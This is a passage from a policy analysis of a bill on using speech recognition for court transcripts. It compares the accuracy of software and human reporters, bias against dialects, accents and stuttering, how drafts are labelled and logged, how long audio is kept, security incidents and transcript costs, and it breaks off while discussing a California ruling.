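Published tests on court audio are scarce. The most relevant one that used court reporters' transcripts is from Quebec. *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (Garneau and Bolduc, 2024) scored three systems on about 30 hours of French recordings. The average word error rate was 15% for Amazon's system, 16% for Whisper and 18% for Google's. Whisper did better when judges read out judgments (12%) than on recordings from a public inquiry, which were mainly testimony (18%). An 18% error rate is equivalent to 45 errors on a 250-word page.

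The software in that test is now more than two years old, and the version of Whisper was medium-sized. French's many identical-sounding endings caused some of the errors, and proper names, slang and dialect caused others. The researchers, one of whom works for a court reporting firm, concluded that all three systems could produce useful drafts but that people needed to review them carefully. They treated the court reporters' transcripts as correct, so the study could not show how often the reporters were wrong.

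The more recent Indian Supreme Court test, from October 2026, counted words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors. The error rate was 82.7% with the four-speaker program and 24.4% with the improved speaker labels, although the speech recogniser was the same. On this audio, most of the errors in the first transcript therefore came from misidentifying who was speaking. A product that scored well on words alone could still produce an unusable record of a hearing with many participants.

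Other recordings give a rough idea of the range of error rates. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* reports a word error rate of 32.4% on body-camera audio, with 84 substitutions, 27 insertions and 46 deletions, but its sample was only 484 words, about two transcript pages. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (Wright, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial and free systems on easier audio, nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. The systems differed little in word error rate, and Whisper was the best of the free ones as long as it did not hallucinate. For a court, the microphones and the type of hearing may therefore matter more than the choice among leading products.

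No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the accuracy of court reporters and software on the same court audio. The closest recent comparison, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), uses American radio. It reports a word error rate of 5.14% for the software, while two human transcribers differed from each other by 2.57%. Radio speech is mostly clear and planned, so the gap between software and people in a courtroom could be quite different.

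*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* describes a 2017 study in which software had slightly lower error rates than human transcribers on two sets of conversations (11% against 11.3%, and 5.8% against 5.9%). The paper calls such comparisons somewhat circular, because the "correct" version of a conversation is itself a human transcript. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) adds that developers can tune a system to a particular test, so software that matches people on that test may not match them on other speech.

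People and speech recognition systems both do badly on very poor audio. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) tested eight systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal with distant, overlapping voices. Whisper did best and got half the material right. In a related experiment with another section of the recording, the best 11 of 40 human transcribers got between 50% and 62% right. Tests on recorded audio don't measure a court reporter's advantage of being in the room, where the reporter can see who is talking and ask people to stop interrupting each other.

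### What court reporters must achieve

Court reporters' certification tests express accuracy as a percentage too, which makes a comparison tempting. NCRA's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)* describes the association's entry-level certificate. Candidates must score 95% on each of three five-minute dictations. NCRA's *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)* sets a higher standard of 96% for live text, which candidates cannot edit. Kansas Courts' *Rule 308* uses the same speeds and percentage as the entry-level tests and converts them into numbers of errors:

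| Test | Words per minute | Required accuracy | Errors allowed in five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry level, literary text | 180 | 95% | 45 |
| Entry level, instructions to a jury | 200 | 95% | 50 |
| Entry level, testimony | 225 | 95% | 57 |
| Live text, testimony | 200 | 96% | 40 |

The error counts in the first three rows come from the Kansas rule, and the count in the last row follows from the percentage. The National Verbatim Reporters Association (NVRA), which certifies voice writers, also requires 95% or 96% accuracy in comparable tests.

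A score of 95% is the minimum for passing an entry-level court reporting test, not the average accuracy of working reporters. It looks equivalent to a word error rate of 5%, but software with that rate is not necessarily as accurate as a certified reporter. An official transcript should also be much better than a test paper, because the reporter can look up names, consult exhibits and proofread before signing. Entry-level candidates get 75 minutes to transcribe each dictation, but they have no case file to consult.

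The tests are also easier than a hearing in some ways. According to NCRA's *Online Skills Testing*, candidates transcribe a recorded dictation in a quiet place of their own. Passing therefore does not show that a candidate could reach 95% when someone mumbles from the far side of a courtroom, and the same is true of software that scores 95% on clean audio.

The scoring differs as well. CalDRA's *Grading Guidelines For The California Certificate in Realtime Reporting Exam*, for a similar state test, count wrong capital letters as errors for candidates who use both upper and lower case, whereas researchers usually ignore capitals when they score software. However, candidates receive any proper names in advance. Two gaps of ten or more words mean automatic failure, even if the rest is perfect. In a 1,000-word test, two ten-word gaps would produce a word error rate of only 2%, so software could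 fail the California exam at that rate.

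## Accents, dialects and speech impediments

Item 2 on the bill's list is whether speech recognition "alters" what people with a speech impediment, unusual speech pattern, accent or dialect say in court. Every transcriber makes some mistakes, so a court needs to know whether the software alters some people's testimony more than others', and whether a court reporter would do better.

### Why software misrepresents some speakers

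The main cause is probably limited training data, since software does badly with pronunciations that were rare in the recordings it learned from. Jamaican Patois, which many linguists consider a separate language, is an extreme case. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a test in which a large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89% on Patois. A smaller version that researchers had trained further on Patois recordings had a rate of 30%.

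Developers can easily miss such problems because they seldom test for them. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 tests that developers had reported for their own models' English. Only 12 took any account of different accents.

Software can also make a transcript of dialect closer to standard English than what was said, because it favours word sequences that were common in its training data. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this preference with GPT-2, an early language model. One Black speaker in the study's recordings said "he a pastor", which had a perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible next words) of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

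Such a correction can change the meaning. In African American English, which has its own consistent rules, an unchanging "be" marks what someone usually does. "He don't be in that neighborhood" means that he isn't usually there. Suppose a witness says this when a lawyer asks whether the defendant spends time near the scene of a robbery. Software that expects standard grammar might well write "He won't be in that neighborhood", which sounds almost the same. The appeal judges would then read a prediction instead of an answer to the lawyer's question. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that earlier research linked recognition errors to this use of "be".

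Stuttered and slurred speech causes different errors. The software may delete a repeated word or turn part of a word into a whole word the speaker never said.

### Black and white American speakers

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues published the best-known measurement of the racial gap in speech recognition accuracy. They ran 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers but only 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

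The relative gap was about as large when Black and white speakers happened to say the same short phrase. The researchers therefore blamed pronunciation more than grammar, and thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. Error rates also rose with the number of dialect features in a clip. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, their typical error rate was close to the white speakers' rate.

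All the white speakers were from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents could explain part of the difference. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest. Across four commercial systems, the average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. But each group had only four speakers, they read word lists, and the tests date from 2022.

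The newest figures come from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models that anyone can download on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The largest version of Whisper had rates of 10.2% and 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

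These rates are far lower than those from 2020, but speech read aloud is much easier to transcribe than conversation, so the difference does not measure how much the software has improved. The best model made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, a larger ratio than in 2020.

Ginjala and colleagues found that the five models containing a language model trained on text did not have wider racial gaps than the other four, although they might have been expected to favour standard English even more strongly. However, everyone read the same sentences, so the test measured the effect of pronunciation and could not show how the software would transcribe a sentence like "He don't be in that neighborhood".

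### Court reporters and African American English

Human court reporters also have trouble with African American English. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official court reporters. Nine native speakers of African American English, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, had ten seconds to finish transcribing it, and also tried to paraphrase it in standard English.

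On average, the 27 court reporters got 82.9% of the words right, and none reached the 95% accuracy their certification requires. Only 59.5% of the sentences were entirely correct. In 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where. One reporter transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood", and another transcribed "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man". The reporters' paraphrases were worse than their transcriptions. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

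The test was harder than a hearing in some ways, because the sentences came without context, the researchers had chosen them for their dialect features, and the reporters could not ask a speaker to repeat anything. But the reporters said the audio was better than what they usually hear in court. In a blog post with the same title as the study, Jones and Kalbfeld write that courts officially encourage reporters to ask for clarification but strongly discourage it in practice.

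Certification does not test court reporters on nonstandard dialects. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers wanted it to cover these dialects and opposed giving their speakers interpreters. Jones has helped develop a dialect training course for transcribers, so he has an interest in one of the remedies.

Reporters may also treat speakers differently on purpose. *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023), by Lauren Harrington of the University of York, cites research on legal transcripts in which transcribers polished the grammar of lawyers and expert witnesses but not ordinary witnesses. Software would probably be more consistent in this respect, since it does not distinguish lawyers from other speakers.

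The Philadelphia reporters got about 17% of the words wrong, and the commercial systems of 2020 got 35% wrong for Black speakers. These figures can't be compared directly because the recordings were completely different. But the Philadelphia study does show that a human reporter doesn't guarantee an accurate record for someone who speaks a dialect. A gap in the software's accuracy between groups of speakers is therefore a reason for a court to keep a reporter only if the reporter's own gap is smaller.

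### Foreign and regional accents

Newer software is not reliably better for people with foreign accents. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people for whom English was a second language. In each set, they compared the error rates for a standard American or southern British accent and for the accent on which the models made the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

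Some newer models were much worse than older ones. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a 2023 model from Meta than with an earlier version of Whisper. Meta had designed its model to cover more languages rather than to have the lowest error rate in English. A court that switched software because of a better overall score could therefore make its record less accurate for some witnesses.

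Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate for Indian-accented English was 13.2% in the medium-sized version but 19.0% in the largest. About half of the largest version's errors were added words, including endless repetitions and invented phrases. For example, "you should just grow sea monkeys" became "we should just go and see what happens". Background noise can also widen the gap between accents. When the researchers added moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but did not rise for Canadian accents.

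Speech recognition systems can have similar error rates for two accents but make different kinds of error. Harrington's 2023 study compared standard southern British English with West Yorkshire English on three commercial systems, using recordings chosen to resemble police interviews. Accent did not significantly predict the word error rate, but the transcripts of West Yorkshire speakers contained more errors that could do damage in an investigation. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington told a House of Lords committee that software had transcribed "it's a bit cut and chop with staff" as "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff".

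Errors that change the meaning but make sense in context are more dangerous than nonsense, which at least alerts a person correcting the draft. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a 2026 study by Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, measured such errors in interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who spoke Punjabi English. The recordings came from linguistic research, not from the police. The software, a version of Whisper adapted for verbatim transcripts, had an error rate of 10.3%. About 60% of the errors were wrong words, and 32.4% of the wrong words changed the meaning but made sense in context. That is about 2% of all words, or five on a 250-word page. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the software would make fewer such errors with other accents.

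People often miss these errors even when they are looking for them. In another York experiment, a speaker said "But yeah, no" and the software wrote "Yeah I know", but only 40% of the participants corrected it. Harrington attributes such lapses to priming, in which people who have read a transcript tend to hear the words they read. A corrected draft like those in Lawrence County could therefore keep some of the software's bias, although a trained court reporter may do better than the participants.

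### Stuttering and slurred speech

For people who stutter, the error rate depends on what counts as a correct transcript. Someone might say, "I had the th the th therapy." A dictation program should write "I had therapy", but a verbatim record should include the repetitions. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 models against both kinds of transcript for 3,430 recorded passages. The table shows results for three of the models.

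| Model | Error rate against the intended sentence | Error rate against the verbatim version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the text so far, which helps them leave a stutter's repetitions out of the transcript. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps more of the repetitions. A court that chose Canary for its low error score on intended sentences would get a less verbatim record than one that chose the CTC model, which ranked fifth on that measure.

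Smoothing can also go wrong. When one speaker said "you're you're you're a bully", Canary wrote "you're bullied", which changes an accusation into an expression of sympathy. Whisper wrote "your your bullet".

Live systems may also cut people off. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a commercial system had a word error rate of 19.8% and a truncation rate of 23.8% for people who stutter. A system that records a whole hearing should not cut speakers off in this way, but its speech detector could still discard quiet or broken sounds.

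Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services. The leading services had word error rates of 1% to 2% for mild cases, but every service had a rate above 51% for severe cases. Instructing GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its rate for severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by stopping it from switching to other languages.

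The study recorded only eight people and did not test human transcribers. All eight wore head-mounted microphones, so error rates in a courtroom could well be higher. Even so, no court should use any of these services unaided for a witness with severe dysarthria. An average for all people with a speech impediment would hide both the poor results for severe cases and the good results for mild ones.

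### What the task force would have to measure

The task force would need to compare how court reporters, software alone, and people correcting the software's drafts transcribe the same speech. It could start cheaply by running current software on the Philadelphia recordings. To score the results, it would need a verbatim reference transcript made by people who know the dialect or the speaker's impediment. They should work without seeing the other transcripts, which could influence what they hear.

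The task force would need more than a word error rate for each group. The Philadelphia researchers counted errors that changed who did what, when or where, which is closer to what matters in a trial. The task force could also count separately how often each method replaced dialect grammar with standard grammar or deleted a repetition. It should report both the gap between groups and each group's error rate. In the test by Ginjala and colleagues, the model with the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups did badly for all of them, and got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers.

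Harrington found an error rate of 30% for one speaker who mumbled. In a group of four, one such speaker could distort the average, so the task force would need dozens of speakers in each group. It would also need comparison speakers from the same region.

Existing recordings would be of limited help. The interviews with Black speakers that Koenecke and colleagues used belong to a public collection, so developers may have trained newer software on them. People also change how they speak depending on who is listening, and may shift towards standard English with a stranger. For this reason, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used only 48 of the collection's more than 220 interviews, those in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. A witness may also shift towards standard English in front of a judge. Relaxed interviews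 could therefore understate how accurate software and reporters would be in court, while prepared sentences in standard English could overstate it.

Real testimony would be the best test, but many federal hearings have no official audio, and courts are unlikely to have records of which witnesses speak a dialect or have a stutter. The task force could instead hold mock hearings in ordinary courtrooms and pay volunteers from each group to testify. Court reporters could ask them to repeat themselves, as in a real hearing.

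## Labels, version data, security and vendors

If a court learned that its transcription software had been leaving out whispered answers, it would have to find every transcript the software had drafted and check each one against the audio. The bill's items on labels and version data would make those transcripts easier to find. No item mentions keeping the audio, although the court could correct very little without it.

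### The federal rule for live drafts

The U.S. Courts guide already requires federal court reporters to mark each page of a live draft transcript "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only" and leave out the certificate. Only parties who ordered the draft may have it, unless the judge lets the press or public see it. The guide recommends that each recipient sign a disclaimer promising not to pass the draft on or cite it as a verbatim record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Court Reporters* page adds that nobody may file any part of the draft with the court.

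The printed label is the weakest part of this arrangement. If a lawyer copies a paragraph into a brief, the header isn't copied with it, and the guide forbids reporters to copy-protect the file. The rule depends mainly on few people having the draft and those people knowing the terms. The certified transcript may also have different page and line numbers, so a quotation from the draft could cite the wrong page or line.

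The same rule would suit machine drafts, with some changes. The disclaimer warns of "nonsensical word combinations" and stray stenotype symbols, which readers can easily spot. Speech recognition errors often read smoothly, so the label should be blunter, for example "Machine draft, not checked against the audio". A court with only a machine draft would also need the recording to make a certified transcript, because it would have no reporter's notes to work from.

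A complete ban on citing machine drafts could hurt litigants who have no other transcript. A court could let them quote a passage once someone has checked it against the audio.

### Whether the label should stay after certification

The best argument for making the mark permanent (item 9) is that people correcting the transcript will miss some of the software's errors, because the draft primes them. A lawyer who knew that software had drafted the transcript would have a reason to ask for the recording when an answer was puzzling.

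But a permanent banner would not show how carefully anyone had checked the text. The bill's wording would also put the banner on voice writers' transcripts. If most courts adopted speech recognition software, readers would soon ignore the banner. Stenotype reporters have long used software to translate their keystrokes, and their certified transcripts carry no such warning.

It would be better to remove the banner at certification and have the certificate describe how the draft was checked. In federal courts, a reporter who files an audio recording of a plea or sentencing instead of a transcript must already certify that they have played it back and found it intelligible. A certificate for a corrected draft could name the software and state that the signer compared the whole text with the audio.

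### Version data and a sample entry

Version data, which the bill calls metadata, is information about how a file was made, stored with the file. The table shows an entry with invented details for the hypothetical tenant whose answer lost the word "not". It is fuller than the entry item 10 describes.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hearing | Pretrial hearing, 14 June 2027, courtroom 3 |
| Audio | Witness microphone, 10:42:17 to 10:42:20 |
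| Tool and version | Example Transcriber 4.2, model of 3 May 2027 |
| Settings | Speech detector on "low"; list of case names no. 11 |
| Machine text | I did tell them they could come in. |
| Certified text | I did not tell them they could come in. |
| Corrected by | J. Doe, court reporter, 15 June 2027, after replaying the audio |
| Hash of previous entry | 7c1e…a40b |
| Hash of this entry | d93f…210c |

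On a strict reading, item 10 would cover only the third row, because it omits corrections by a person. The settings belong in the entry because a stricter speech detector or a different list of names can change the text even when the version stays the same. As a rough equivalent, federal courts may require human reporters to file copies of their personal dictionaries, which another reporter would need to translate the notes if the first fell ill.

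Anyone who can edit an ordinary file can usually edit its version data too, and converting or printing the file may remove that data. The hashes in the last two rows make tampering visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single letter produces a different code. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so someone who deleted "not" from the certified text would have to recalculate every later entry to hide the change. A person who controlled the whole log could do that, so the court should send the latest hash each day to someone outside its control, such as the appeals court.

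Even a perfect log shows only that nobody has altered the entries since they were made. If J. Doe misheard the tenant, the log would preserve the mistake. The log could also contain sealed testimony, so it would need the same protection as the transcript.

### Keeping the audio

The recording is the best evidence of a disputed word, because the judge can replay the audio from the witness's microphone and check whether the witness said "not". But if the Judicial Conference approved live machine text as a recording method, a court might treat the text as the original record and delete the audio. Federal clerks must keep original records for ten years, and even that may be too short for someone serving a 20-year sentence.

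According to the federal guide, a court may struggle to restore a recording that is several years old, even if it still uses the same vendor. Digital systems must therefore be able to export recordings in a form that people can play without the vendor's software. They must also normally record at least four separate channels. Courts should keep the channels separate so that a transcriber can turn down a loud lawyer to hear the witness.

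Someone could edit the recording, but a hash calculated when the hearing ends would reveal later changes. The longer a court keeps recordings, however, the more there is for a hacker to steal.

### Security risks from the microphone to the installer

Speech recognition can expose confidential conversations before any data leaves the courtroom. A microphone on the defence table can pick up a client whispering to a lawyer, which is normally privileged, meaning that the other side has no right to hear it. An audio recording can capture the whisper too, but someone has to listen to the recording to find it. Speech recognition turns it into searchable text and might display it on the judge's screen within seconds. Relaxing the speech detector to catch whispered bench conferences would make it more likely to pick up these whispers too. Mute buttons help, as does switching off the microphones during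 breaks.

Many speech recognition products send the audio to the vendor's servers. Federal courts that use digital recording must have a written security plan that addresses unencrypted files sent over the internet and unauthorised listening to sealed hearings. The guide also tells court reporters not to use an outside transcription centre for grand jury proceedings, which are secret. That advice predates today's cloud services but also applies to them. A court can avoid outside servers by running the software on its own computers, but it then has to secure them.

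A vendor may want to keep courtroom recordings to train its software. Testimony about abuse or trade secrets could then remain in the vendor's collection after the case ended, even if a judge later sealed the file. But the recordings could also supply dialects that training data often lacks. A court could allow training only on selected public hearings.

Encryption does not protect stored files from someone who signs in with a working password, such as a dishonest employee or a hacker who has stolen one. A court therefore also needs hashes to detect changes and a separate backup to reverse them.

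Attackers can break into a computer through the software itself, as happened in 2024 with a program from Justice AV Solutions (JAVS), an American company that makes courtroom recording systems and claims more than 10,000 installations worldwide. Rapid7 (2024), a cybersecurity company, investigated an alert on a customer's computer on 10 May and traced it to JAVS Viewer 8.3.7, a program for playing recordings. The customer had downloaded the installer from JAVS's official website on 5 March. The installer contained a malicious file that let attackers take control of the computer. It was called "fffmpeg.exe", with one more "f" than the legitimate file.

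The infected installer had a valid digital signature, but the signature belonged to "Vanguard Tech Limited", not JAVS, so a signature protects a court only if someone checks whose it is. On 2 April, more than five weeks before Rapid7 began its investigation, a Twitter user warned about malware on the JAVS download page. On 13 May Rapid7 found a second infected installer still on the site.

JAVS said it had identified "attempts to replace" the file, withdrawn the version and found no compromise of its source code or other products. Rapid7 concluded that the company's website was the source of the infection. JAVS did not respond to questions about the discrepancy, according to The Record's *Courtroom recording software compromised with backdoor installer*. Neither Rapid7 nor The Record reported that attackers had altered a court recording. But an attacker who controlled a courthouse computer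 could probably have accessed any recordings its user could open.

### Attacks on the federal courts' own systems

Transcripts would still be at risk if courts kept them from vendors, because federal courts file them in a case management system that hackers have already entered. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), published in August, acknowledged "sophisticated and persistent" attacks on the system. A week later, Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) described a report on the breach. The hackers had used stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server, and searched specifically for sealed records. The report did not identify them, but two people familiar with the matter said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group.

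Only in May 2025 had the courts begun introducing multifactor authentication, a basic protection that requires more than a password. After the breach, some courts accepted sealed documents only on paper. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2025) returned to electronic filing that September, but replaced certain sensitive documents in the system with a notice telling readers to contact the court. Transcripts and audio recordings of sealed hearings need similar treatment.

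In March 2026 two judges presented a faster plan to replace the federal courts' case management system, which is nearly 30 years old and gives the public access to over a billion records. Six courts are testing the first components this year, according to U.S. Courts' *Judges Outline Accelerated Modernization of Case Management System* (2026). District courts will start using parts of the new system first, then appeals and bankruptcy courts, and the judges expect to finish two to three years earlier than planned. The upgrade could cost $800 million, according to Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*. The fee for viewing records online will rise from 10 to 12 cents a page for five years from 1 January 2027 to help pay for it. The new system will not protect state courts, which run their own systems.

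An attack on a contractor can also stop work in many courts at once. In October 2026 hackers disrupted the Bankruptcy Noticing Center, which BAE Systems runs and which sends notices for all federal bankruptcy courts. Greig (2026), in *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*, reported that the courts declared an emergency so that judges could extend deadlines. BAE said the attackers had taken no data. If these courts all used the same vendor for automatic transcription, one attack could stop their transcripts too.

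### What vendor guidance could contain

State courts already have some guidance on choosing vendors, the subject of item 11. *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), a nonbinding guide from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), lists transcription among the tasks for which courts should usually buy a product rather than build one. The table pairs some of the guide's recommended contract terms with checks a court could make.

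| Problem | Contract term | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor reuses recordings | The court owns its data; no training, resale or analysis without written permission | Audit the vendor's data handling |
| Vendor changes the model | Advance notice and a right to test the change | Run the old and new versions on the same recordings |
| Hidden components or partners | A list of all underlying software and subcontractors | Compare the list with new security warnings |
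| Contract ends | Export in an agreed format, then permanent deletion | Try an export before signing |

The term on model changes matters especially for transcripts, because an update that improves average accuracy can reduce accuracy for some accents. NCSC also advises courts to keep the right to refuse updates they have not properly vetted. Courts should use that right carefully, since an update may fix a security flaw.

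The list of underlying software would help a court quickly find out whether it used a component that hackers had compromised. It would not necessarily have exposed the JAVS attack, in which the installer contained a file that JAVS had not put there. To detect the attack, the court's technicians would have had to check the installer's signature before running it.

Item 11 concerns people's safety and privacy and does not mention accuracy, but a secure product is still a bad purchase if it garbles testimony. NCSC recommends testing before deployment. The federal guide on digital audio recommends testing in a courtroom instead of an office demonstration, which would also suit speech recognition. Vendors should have to report errors by type of hearing and group of speakers.

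A small county court may not have the lawyers or the bargaining power to insist on such terms. A state could negotiate one contract for all its courts, but they might then all depend on one company. Vendors cannot sit on the task force, so the task force should ask them in writing which terms they would accept before it recommends any.

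## Costs, the shortage of court reporters and trials in working courts

Capturing what is said in court costs money, and so does transcribing it. In federal courts, taxpayers mostly pay for the capture and litigants for the transcripts. Speech recognition could make transcripts cheaper to produce, but whether litigants would benefit depends on how courts set transcript fees.

### Who pays for a transcript

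A federal court reporter earns a salary for attending hearings and a fee for each transcript page that a party orders. Reporters must buy their own supplies, according to the U.S. Courts guide, so the fee is not all profit. But the court gives them an office, and they may prepare these transcripts during working hours when no judge needs them, so their salaries partly subsidise the transcripts.

The Judicial Conference sets the maximum rates. The current ones took effect on 1 October 2024, according to U.S. Courts, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Transcript Pricing* page still lists them. The first party to order a transcript pays the rate for an original, and the other parties pay a lower rate for copies. At these rates, a 200-page day of testimony costs the following:

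| Delivery | Original, per page | Original, 200 pages | Copy for the other side | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 30 days (ordinary) | $4.40 | $880 | $220 | $1,100 |
| Within 7 days (expedited) | $5.85 | $1,170 | $220 | $1,390 |
| Next day (daily) | $7.30 | $1,460 | $290 | $1,750 |

A party appealing after a ten-day trial of this kind would pay $8,800 for an ordinary transcript. Two increases together raised the ordinary rate by 21% from $3.65 a page, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Notice of Judicial Conference Maximum Transcript Fee Rates*.

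Anyone can download a transcript from PACER 90 days after the reporter files it. At the new price of 12 cents a page, 200 pages will cost $24. This helps journalists and researchers, but appellants usually need the transcript sooner and are often the first to order it.

Fees vary by state. North Dakota's reporters charged $3.25 a page in early 2025, a rate unchanged since 2014. In California, a litigant whose court has no reporter available may have to hire one, which can cost more than $3,000 per hearing, according to a CalMatters article republished by The Mendocino Voice (2026).

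### What a machine draft would change

Suppose a transcription service types up a day of proceedings from an audio recording, and the transcript runs to 200 pages. At 250 words a page and 150 words a minute, the recording contains about five and a half hours of speech. According to NCRA's white paper, typing takes four hours per hour of audio, so the job would take about 22 hours. If correcting a machine draft took half as long, as the judge and reporter in Lawrence County estimate for their court, the job would take 11 hours. At an assumed wage of $35 an hour, the labour would cost $385 instead of $770. It could not cost much less than $190, because the corrector would need five and a half hours to listen to the whole recording, unless they skipped parts or played it faster.

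A stenotype reporter would probably save less, because the reporter's own software already turns the keystrokes into a draft.

| Cost | Who pays now | Likely effect of a corrected machine draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporter's time in court | The court | None if the reporter stays; lower if the court switches to recording |
| Microphones, recording and monitoring | The court | Higher in courtrooms that do not already record |
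| Preparing the transcript | The reporter or transcription service | Lower, perhaps by half when typing from audio |
| Page fees | Whoever orders the transcript | None unless the court lowers its rates |
| Software, audio storage and security | The court or transcription service | Higher |

Litigants would not automatically benefit if speech recognition made transcripts cheaper to produce. Each federal district court sets its own transcript fees, up to national maximums, and the fee per page does not depend on how long the page took to prepare. If fees stayed the same, the reporter or transcription service would keep the savings. To answer the bill's questions about costs, the task force would need to study both what transcripts cost to produce and what people pay for them.

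Fees for speed would be the hardest to justify. Next-day delivery adds $580 to the price of a 200-page original, but software can draft a day's text within hours, so the delay would come mainly from correction. Live drafts would face even more competition. When only one party orders a reporter's live draft, it pays up to $3.70 a page, or $740 for 200 pages, for uncertified text. A court with its own speech recognition could offer uncertified text for much less, although the text might be less accurate.

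Software could also draft a transcript of every hearing, including the many for which nobody orders one. Correcting them all would be wasteful, so a court could keep the audio and pay for correction only when someone needed a certified transcript.

### Evidence of a shortage

The most detailed recent figures on the shortage of reporters come from California. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2026), in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, collected several of them:

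- Los Angeles County's trial court said it held more than 332,000 hearings without a verbatim record in 2023.
- Santa Clara County's court counted more than 56,000 that year in which the parties had no record unless they hired a reporter.
- The California Access to Justice Commission estimated that courts provided no means of making a transcript in over a million civil, family and probate hearings in the year to March 2024. That was more than 70% of hearings in those categories.

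The two county figures come from courts that were justifying their own decisions to start recording and so had a reason to emphasise the problem. But nobody in the case disputed that many hearings had no record, though the two sides disagreed about the cause.

The figures count hearings without a record rather than missing reporters. California courts used to routinely provide reporters for civil trials, but many stopped after budget cuts, so some of the gap began as a decision about spending.

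Hiring figures are better evidence of a shortage. The Mendocino Voice reported that the Los Angeles court had 92 vacancies for reporters in August 2026, down from 106 a year earlier. The court was offering a $50,000 signing bonus, and $25,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate. The state's courts put reporters' median pay with benefits at more than $200,000, not counting income from transcripts. If courts cannot fill jobs on those terms, qualified people are probably scarce.

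Court reporters' organisations blame the courts for the shortage. Their lawyer, Scott Kronland, said some courts had effectively frozen hiring, while reporting schools were full and had waiting lists. The organisations also expect more reporters because California now certifies voice writers, who need much less training than stenotype reporters, and recognises licences from some other states. They may be right that the shortage will ease, since vacancies have fallen, but Los Angeles would need more than six years to fill its remaining posts at 14 a year.

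There is much less evidence for the country as a whole. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey conducted with the National Center for State Courts, questioned 116 judges and other staff of state and local courts, and 59% said they had experienced staff shortages in the previous year. But they found clerks' jobs the hardest to fill, so the survey does not establish a national shortage of court reporters. A national count of vacancies, retirements and newly certified reporters would be one of the most useful things the task force could produce, although the bill does not require one.

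### The California ruling of 10 August 2026

California law allows courts to record hearings electronically when no reporter is available, but only in misdemeanour cases, minor infractions and civil cases worth less than $35,000. It bans recording in other cases, including divorce, child custody and domestic violence restraining orders. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held, in *Jameson v. Desta*, that courts must provide a free official reporter to litigants who cannot afford one. Many courts then failed to do so because they had too few reporters.

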